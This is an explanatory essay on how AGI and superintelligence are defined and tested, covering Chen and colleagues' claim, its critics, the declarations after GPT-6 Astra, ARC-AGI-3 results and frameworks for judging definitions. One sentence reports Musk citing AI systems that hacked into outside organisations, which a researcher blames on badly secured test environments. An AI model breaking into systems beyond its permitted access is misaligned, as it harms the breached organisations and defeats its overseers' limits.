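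Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they rely on clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. They also want people to judge machines by behaviour, as they judge one another.

Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists four things that they don't require: perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design, and superintelligence. They sort the evidence into three levels:

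- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues said in February that the best models had reached the first two levels. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The mathematical proofs that AI companies have announced since then are relevant to the third level, which Chen and colleagues did not claim models had reached.

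Their conclusion compares models with individual people, none of whom can do everything. So an AI could meet their standard and still lose to a specialist at each task, as the AI with three marks out of seven did.

Chen and colleagues also answered a series of objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and cognitive biases too |
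| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent |
| Models need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |
| Models have no picture of the physical world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances |

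Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous found some of these replies too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it bias when a critic counts human movement among those abilities. The reply about errors is also incomplete because, as another commenter noted, a professor can usually say which answers she is unsure about, so other people know when to check them. The reply about chess masters is convincing if the question is how well a system plays now, but it doesn't answer someone who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

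The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the whole method. He argued that a table storing a reply to every possible message could hold any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. He accepted that such a table might be larger than the visible universe, but said this didn't affect the point. He also denied that treating humans and machines differently is biased, comparing it to a shopper who can normally recognise fruit at a glance but should look more carefully after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit.

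Maudlin is right that knowing how a system works can change what we can conclude from its answers. That knowledge matters for predicting what the system will do next, because a lookup table has no reply to a message its makers left out. It matters less for judging a task the system has already done, because whether a diagnosis is correct doesn't depend on how the system produced it.

### Real intelligence and its imitation

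Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, criticizes Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply tasks that need intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because defining intelligence by performance doesn't distinguish it from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics and language is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself.

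He then argues that AI can only imitate intelligence. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller don't perform real magic, however good the show, because they use ordinary sleight of hand. He says a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings, so better engineering can only make the imitation more convincing.

Chen and colleagues could easily avoid the circle by listing the tasks, such as proving theorems and translating poems, without using the word "cognitive". The comparison with magic is stronger, but only on the question of whether a machine understands what it is doing. A magician only seems to saw a woman in half, whereas a machine that seems to have proved a theorem may really have proved it, and a proof checker can confirm this. One of Feser's readers asked whether there was any particular thing that computers would never be able to do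 for lack of real intelligence. Feser's article doesn't name one, so his argument leaves open whether machines could outperform people at everything.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers it circular to treat thoughtful-looking text from a language model as a sign of thought. Engineers train the models to produce such text, so the same standard serves both to build the system and to test it.

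This is a good objection to the 73% result, since sounding human is close to what the engineers trained the model to do, but it is weaker against tests with an independent outcome. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He worries more about tasks in which words are supposed to convey something beyond themselves. A lonely man may feel consoled by a model's comforting sentences while he becomes more isolated. He might say the machine had done its job, though a therapist might disagree.

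A further reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), notes that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. This matters because AGI has other meanings, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work.

### The declarations after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about Astra's place in history, not a report that it had passed a test. Brockman had said that people might look back on Astra as the start of a new era, much as the first smartphone started one without having every feature of today's phones.

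Brockman also said, more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there," in an interview that AGI Society quotes. Earlier in that interview, which took place before the launch, he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI sounded unsettled, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society also notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

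Without a definition, nobody can check such a claim. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. He separates generality from level of ability, saying that a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely express themselves. By his definition, Huang was several years late. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman was probably early by that definition, because Bauschard says the public evidence doesn't yet show that Astra does this. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster.

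ARC Prize, whose test gave Astra its most striking result, refused to call the model AGI. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used about half as many actions per level of ARC-AGI-3 as the median person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that its researchers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without the adapter, and Astra did not do so.

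ARC Prize's caution follows from its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire *any* human skill as efficiently as a person. Success at one family of games can't show that a system meets this definition. Walsh, an expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), goes further and says the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Astra against the proposed tests

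A week after the launch, AGI Society compared what was known about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The evidence differs a great deal from one test to another:

| Test | What it examines | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | conversation that people can't tell from a human's | results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | making something that its designers can't explain from the system's design | results from earlier GPT models |
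| ARC-AGI-3 | learning unfamiliar games without instructions | direct, from ARC Prize |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | very hard academic questions | 57.2% |

The comparison uses earlier models as evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, but a new model may not keep every ability of an old one. The percentages for the last two tests also don't show whether people would do better. That would require human scores obtained under the same conditions.

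AGI Society's list also includes tests of physical skill. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A language model can't attempt this without a robot, and its mathematics scores don't predict how well it would do with one. According to AGI Society, Astra has not yet been tested directly on several of the proposed components of general intelligence.

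Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists tasks such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The criticism is fair, because hardly any human could do one of them, let alone eight. An AI that failed at eight of the ten could still count as generally intelligent by the standard of Chen and colleagues, so the two tests measure different things.

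AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Astra translated and checked the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, but a different OpenAI model found it.

### Claims that machines have gone beyond people

In August, before Astra's release, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that AI might already have reached the "singularity", a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. Musk cited AI systems that had hacked into outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Live Science reports that the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed the hacking on badly secured test environments. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said people could identify a singularity only in hindsight, because from any point on an exponential curve the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat.

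Musk made a stronger claim on November 22, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports his statement that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He didn't name the system or give specific evidence in the post. Yann LeCun replied that there was still no "level 5" self-driving car, one that needs no human help in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't yet do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

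If fair tests confirm them, LeCun's examples refute the universal claim for present systems, but not every claim of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires superiority only in cognitive performance, and only in *virtually* all domains, so its defenders could allow a few exceptions and dispute whether a child's dexterity counts. But one proof, however important, falls far short of showing superiority in virtually all domains.

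VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) takes a position between the two. It says that AI has clearly crossed a threshold, but that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. If so, people and AI systems still do better together than the systems do alone, and the systems would fail the "human obsolescence" standard that Genewein and colleagues considered.

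The main declarations therefore differ both in what they assert and in what they offer as a standard:

| Who | When | Claim | Standard offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | general intelligence, at the level of individual humans | sufficient breadth and depth, with no exact threshold |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, in his personal opinion | none |
| Huang | September 2026 | AGI | none |
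| Musk | November 2026 | superintelligence | none |

### Panels, checklists and scores

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether AGI had arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traces how its terms changed. Public reports indicate that under the partnership that began in 2019, OpenAI would make the initial decision. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology and offer it through its own cloud service until the panel did so, so a delay would benefit Microsoft and hurt OpenAI.

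In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The companies haven't said publicly whether the panel still has any function. A panel makes it harder for one company to decide in its own favour, but its members would still have to agree on what to look for.

The forecasting site Metaculus handles this by writing a checklist before the event. For its question about the first general AI system, one system has to do all of the following:

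- pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

With the checklist, forecasters know exactly what they are predicting. But even a perfect system could lose several marks because of errors in MMLU's answer key, and the checklist can produce odd results. A system that cured several diseases would fail if it couldn't build the car, and one that met all four conditions might still be unable to look after a child.

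The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, uses a vote. Under its rule, AGI exists when most members of its panel agree that it does. This avoids arguments about model cars, but the result can depend on what exactly the members vote on. Suppose three of them agree that AGI must be both broad enough and strong enough, and disagree about whether a particular system is:

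| | Broad enough? | Strong enough? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

For each condition, most of them think the system meets it, yet most of them deny that it is AGI. The system would therefore pass if they voted on each condition separately, but fail if they voted only on the conclusion. Each person's views are consistent, and either result can be reached without further testing of the system.

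Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a score instead. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt tests from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed to classify human mental abilities. The score has ten equally weighted components, including knowledge and perception. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%. The models did well on the components that depend most on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

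Unlike a vote, a score like this shows where a system is weak, but the total can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on nine components and none on memory would score 90%, even if it forgot every colleague's name overnight. It wouldn't count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires a match on all ten components. Even a score of 100% would show only that a system had reached the level of a well-educated adult, not that it exceeded the best person at anything.

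### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for assessing the definitions themselves. It rates each one as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. **Testability.** Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. **Generality.** Does it require success across very different domains, or on tasks for which nobody prepared the system?
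3. **Autonomy.** Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. **Comparison.** Does it specify the standard, such as an average adult or an expert?
5. **Stability.** Will the same rule mean the same thing over time, even after revisions?

There is no overall score because adding up the ratings would hide the disagreements they are meant to reveal. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition false. OpenAI could gain from either answer, since a claim of AGI may attract investors and a denial may keep regulators away.

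Aguilera Briones then tests one strong claim: that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The ratings and results for five families of definitions are as follows:

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
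| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

The claim passes only under the lowest-rated family of definitions. It compares the AI with a well-educated adult, which sounds demanding, but only on tasks that the claimant has chosen. Under the psychometric definition, the AI would have to match the same adult on all ten components. The claim cannot be judged under a sixth position, which is that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable.

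These results describe the systems in studies from 2024 and 2025, not Astra. The evidence on learning, for example, was the low winning score in the 2025 ARC competition. Astra's later result on a newer version of the test removes much of that evidence, although ARC Prize still doesn't certify Astra as AGI. A system with better memory might also change the result for the psychometric family.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, reconstructed the claim from arguments that people commonly make, and did all the scoring alone, so the ratings need independent checks. Nobody yet knows whether other assessors would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses a professional interest in seeing institutions adopt the framework.

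Huang and Brockman both have an interest in the answer, since Huang's company sells chips that AI systems run on and Brockman was judging his own company's product. ARC Prize has an interest too, because it exists to design tests that AI can't yet pass. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to give more weight to the published results than to anyone's summary of them.

### Could more evidence end the dispute?

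In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts". People who understand such a concept still disagree about how to apply it, and no amount of evidence settles the matter. Art and democracy are standard examples. Calling something a work of art is partly praise, and people value different things in art, such as skill, originality or feeling. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

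Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" has several of these features: it expresses approval, it combines many abilities, and people revise its meaning when new cases appear. But Gallie also required the rival users to share an example they all accept as genuine, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do here. Chen and colleagues take human beings as their example, but Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, although LeCun is one of the most prominent people in that discussion.

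Evidence can still settle a good deal, because people who disagree about definitions can agree on whether Astra solved a puzzle or whether a car drove itself across a city. The definitions lead to different conclusions mainly when a system is strong in some areas and weak in others. A system that equalled the best person on every task on everybody's list, including driving, making coffee and remembering names, would pass the performance, economic, psychometric and learning tests all at once, and their supporters would have little left to argue about. Feser would still say that the system wasn't intelligent, because his objection doesn't depend on how well it performs.
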